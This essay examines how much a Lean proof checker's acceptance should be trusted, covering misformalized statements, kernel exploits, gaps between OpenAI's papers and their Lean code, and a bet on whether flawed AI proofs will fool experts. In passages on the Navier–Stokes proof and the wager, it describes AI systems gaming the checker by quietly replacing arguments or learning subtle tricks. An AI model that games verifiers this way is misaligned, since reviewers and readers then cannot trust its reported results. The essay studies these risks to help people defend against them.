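Mathematicians call an explicit example like this a witness. Because Alpöge gave one, readers don't have to trust Claude or a proof checker, only a page of algebra and the short argument that it settles the question. They may still not learn much from the example. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

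### When a witness isn't enough

A counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might be just as easy to check. If the sequence from some number entered a new cycle, anyone could compute the sequence and see a number repeat, as 13 does after ten steps under the 5n + 1 rule.

But the sequence might grow forever instead, and then running it would never confirm the claim, because even after a billion steps without reaching 1, it could still come down later. Running the sequence could expose a false witness by reaching 1, but confirming a true one would require a proof that the sequence never comes down. Readers would then be back to trusting whoever or whatever had checked that proof.

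OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December 2026, has the same difficulty. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. OpenAI describes how to construct such a space, but showing that it is a counterexample requires ruling out every possible smooth correspondence with the ordinary sphere, which no finite list of trials can do.

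Other valid proofs give no example at all. A standard one shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2 to the power √2. If it is rational, it is the example we want. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

This gives an irrational number raised to an irrational power with a rational result. One of the two cases must hold, so an example exists, but the argument doesn't establish which. Mathematicians call such proofs non-constructive. They are common and respectable, and Lean's standard axioms allow them.

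A genuine disproof of Collatz could therefore have left out the counterexample. Its absence was still a reason to look harder, and one useful check was whether the proof used the Collatz rule at all. If the rule for odd numbers were to add one, instead of multiplying by three and adding one, every sequence would reach 1, because each odd number above 1 would lead in two steps to a smaller number. Kumar's proof of `False` would also "disprove" this true statement.

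### How much a pass should change a belief

Bayes' rule combines doubts about a theorem with trust in the checker. Let p be the probability, before the check, that a proof establishes the theorem its author claims. Let f be the chance that a proof passes even though it doesn't establish that theorem. If good proofs always pass, the probability after a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 strangers each claim to have disproved a famous conjecture, and 100 of them are right. If one bad proof in a thousand passes the checks, about 100 of the 99,900 bad proofs pass, along with the 100 good ones. A proof that passes is therefore about as likely to be bad as good.

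| Chance that the proof is good, before the check | After a pass, f = 1 in 10 | After a pass, f = 1 in 1,000 | After a pass, f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (a routine lemma) | 98.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 50% (a question that divides experts) | 91% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 0.1% (a stranger's sensational disproof) | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Passing the same checks can make a routine lemma practically certain but leave a sensational claim at even odds, because confidence in a theorem also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* says that mathematicians were divided on the Jacobian conjecture, whereas most believed the Riemann hypothesis. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture therefore deserved less initial doubt than a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have.

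The value of f depends on who wrote the proof. Honest mistakes very rarely trigger a kernel bug, so f is tiny for an honest author. For someone who already had Kumar's exploit in July 2026 and submitted it to an unpatched kernel and an old nanoda, f was 1. The formula then gives back p, so passing the checks was no evidence for the theorem.

The value of f for a stranger's proof is hard to estimate today. De Moura describes AI agents as "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel, but a bad proof now has to get past more checkers if the reader uses them all.

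This calculation can also account for a missing counterexample. If half of all good disproofs name a counterexample and fakes built from `False` never do, then the absence of one halves the odds that the proof is good. A 50% chance that it is good would fall to one in three.

Better kernels can reduce f only up to a point, because f also covers valid proofs of the wrong theorem. If 1% of bad claims pass because the formal statement is easier to prove than the advertised one, f is at least 1%, however good the kernel is. The sensational disproof in the bottom row would then have only about a 9% chance of being good after it passes.

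### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't say what its informal description claims. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one deliberately. It concerns the Goldbach conjecture, in the form that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The change comes down to this:

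```
intended:    p + q = n
submitted:   p + q - n = 0
```

The two lines mean the same thing in school arithmetic but not in Lean, whose natural numbers include no negative numbers. Subtraction there stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the submitted line for every n from 6 upwards, and the submitted version of the conjecture has a trivial proof. Karazoupis ran the proof through comparator.live, and all six kernel checks accepted it.

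They were right to do so, because the proof does prove the statement they received. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the correct sum only for 6. Trying a few small cases is an easy way to test a suspicious statement, and here trying 20 is enough.

Mistakes that make a theorem harder to prove are less dangerous. In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version has no valid proof because it is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A supposed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture contained the same mistake in July 2025. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked about it in the Lean community's chat, and six minutes later a user pointed out that the sequence from 0 never reaches 1. The proof was about 140 lines long and had never compiled. After someone repaired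 its imports, Lean reported 32 errors.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean repository before believing its author's claims, particularly if an AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
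4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Comparator and external checkers help with the last two. Even compiling a proof can be difficult. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

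Answering the first question requires a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Such a reader can usually answer it easily when the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have checked. For newer mathematics, the definitions may not exist yet. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

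The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the unusual groups defined there. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the classification false, and then it would have no valid proof. The proof is weaker evidence if the same system could adjust both the definitions and the proof until they fit.

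Buzzard also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he found about 38 (13%) whose code "does not even state, let alone prove" the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

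These gaps don't show that the papers are wrong, and Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. He thinks the company published before some formalizations were complete. He has no particular reason to expect the rest of the code to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run them for many of the papers.

Smaller projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland, a website whose Lean files are AI-written, used Buzzard's questions to check 26 of them. Six kernels accepted every file. The site's AI agents then compared the files with its pages and found 13 statements that went beyond what the files proved.

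### When the code and the paper differ

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof beside it may be a different proof from the one Lean checked. This became an issue with OpenAI's most publicized result of the autumn, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that the company announced on 8 September 2026. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers (2026)* reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

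Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code and found two differences. The first is in a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation by the size of its input. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The extra derivative probably does no harm to the main theorem, because the inputs are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. The second difference is more substantial, because the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure and uses a different argument to do so.

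Bastounis and colleagues, for example, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean accepted the statement even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

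A system that only has to produce a proof Lean accepts has an incentive to repair or replace an argument that doesn't work. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but not that the paper's lemmas are, so the lemmas still need ordinary peer review. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

They also give a theoretical argument that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than predicting whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do for all programs. But their result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate.

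Some leading users of Lean take a similar view of the Navier–Stokes result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt that the solution is correct, because Lean accepted the formal proof. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but one who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately. The same applies to OpenAI's result on the four-dimensional sphere, because GeekRadar notes that the Lean proof takes a different route from the papers.

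The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a statement can differ from the intended problem before anyone translates it into Lean. Most people understand the problem to be about fluids without an outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The official problem has several versions, and OpenAI's result answers those that allow a force. A perfect formalization of one of those versions would contain the same loophole.

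### Wrong statements are more common than kernel exploits

Buzzard's 13% is close to the 15.2% of problems that an automatic comparison flagged as mismatched in DeepSeek's version of miniF2F, although the two counts measure different things. Neither figure is a rate of false theorems, because some of the mismatches are harmless or openly acknowledged.

Kernel exploits have been much rarer. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) includes a dated list of earlier discussions about trusting Lean proofs, which Niels Voss compiled in December 2025. The list covers a little over two years and describes only one soundness bug in the kernel, which Carneiro found while developing lean4lean. Most of the other tricks on the list relied on metaprograms, compiled code or weak graders. Kernel exploits became more common with the eight bugs of July and August 2026, but people mostly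 used those bugs in bug reports and tests. The Collatz disproof stands out because its author presented it as a famous result.

This record omits both exploits and mistakes in statements that nobody has noticed. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. A cheat who writes the statement may also prefer misformalization, because a misleading definition is easier to produce than a kernel exploit and no software update will make the checkers reject it. A cheat who has to prove someone else's statement doesn't have this option, unless that statement is already wrong.

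### Standards for claimed solutions

For this reason, Rute argued in December 2025 that the Lean community should agree on formal statements of well-known open problems before anyone claims to have solved them. He also wanted clear guidance for people who claim a solution. For instance, an added axiom might be acceptable for an established result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

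Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it would either accept the proof or report the first problem with the submission. Joseph Myers pointed out that this would take preparatory work. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, already relied on more than 4,000 lines of general definitions that were not yet in Mathlib.

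Timothy Chow suggested starting with famous conjectures. With an ordinary lemma in a new paper, even an honest author and a careful referee may struggle to establish that the Lean version has the same meaning. He also wanted people to specify what kind of adversary they are guarding against. A government that wants others to adopt a weak encryption scheme has far more resources than an AI model that finds bugs by accident, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake is a different problem.

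Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who need it most, because they would believe their chatbot instead. He is probably right about them, but an agreed statement would help everyone else. The user who rejected the 2025 Collatz proof had to notice the missing condition on zero. With an agreed statement, comparator could have rejected the proof automatically.

### What expert readers add

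Even with checks of this kind, people who read the proof still have a role. Reviewers of Kumar's Collatz proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. They had plenty of clues, including a famous problem, an unbelievable claim and a short proof that barely dealt with the mathematics.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticized and used it. They have defended this view since 1979, and they call OpenAI's release of 722 papers industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention that such criticism needs. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is less hostile to Lean. He says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a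 result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that attention is scarce, and the Collatz proof got an unusual amount of it. Their account of belief fits the Navier–Stokes result less well, since mathematicians accepted it before they could follow the written proof. For such results, human readers may do more good by studying the statement and its definitions than by trying to referee the whole proof.

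### A wager on fooling the experts

In September 2026, the Lean programmer Thomas and his colleague Max bet $256 on whether experts will keep catching false proofs. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and is found to be flawed only after at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined it and at least 48 hours have passed. The flaw can be a subtle misstatement or an exploit of Lean itself. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

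Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects investment in AI to produce more models trained against Lean, and expects those models to learn tricks too subtle for a quick human review to catch. He has also learned from his experience in computer security that no system is completely safe. For example, the Rowhammer attack changes bits in a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, and no proof about the software would rule that out.

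Thomas also expects models to try to cheat, but he is betting that investigators will catch them afterwards. An exploit has to get past the kernel and also look normal under every other test experts can invent, and exploits tend to be brittle. Lean's elaborator, for example, rejects the malformed declaration in the Collatz proof. Most ways of tampering with Lean also require distinctive commands that a text search can find. An exported proof contains no running code, so experts can examine it without risk.

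His argument is strongest for kernel exploits in short proofs. He worries about a small exploit hidden in a huge development, since models can now easily write 100 million lines. He also admits he has said little about mistakes in the trusted statement.

The bet runs until September 2027. Two false proofs published since the summer would not win it for Max. Trail of Bits and Karazoupis both explained the trick when they published, so experts had nothing left to discover. Comparator's usual settings would also have rejected the Trail of Bits proof. OpenAI's 38 incomplete formalizations come closer to winning the bet, because Buzzard's count appeared more than a month after their release. But OpenAI had not presented them as proofs of the main theorems, so it would be hard to call them flawed.

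Thomas seems more likely to win if the flaw has to be in the kernel, because an exploit now has to get past many checkers and experts have many tools for examining it. Max has a better chance with a wrong definition in a large project, because every checker will accept it and there is no strange behaviour to detect. To catch it, someone has to read the definitions and know what they should be. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means reading about 5,600 lines, which is a lot for 48 hours.
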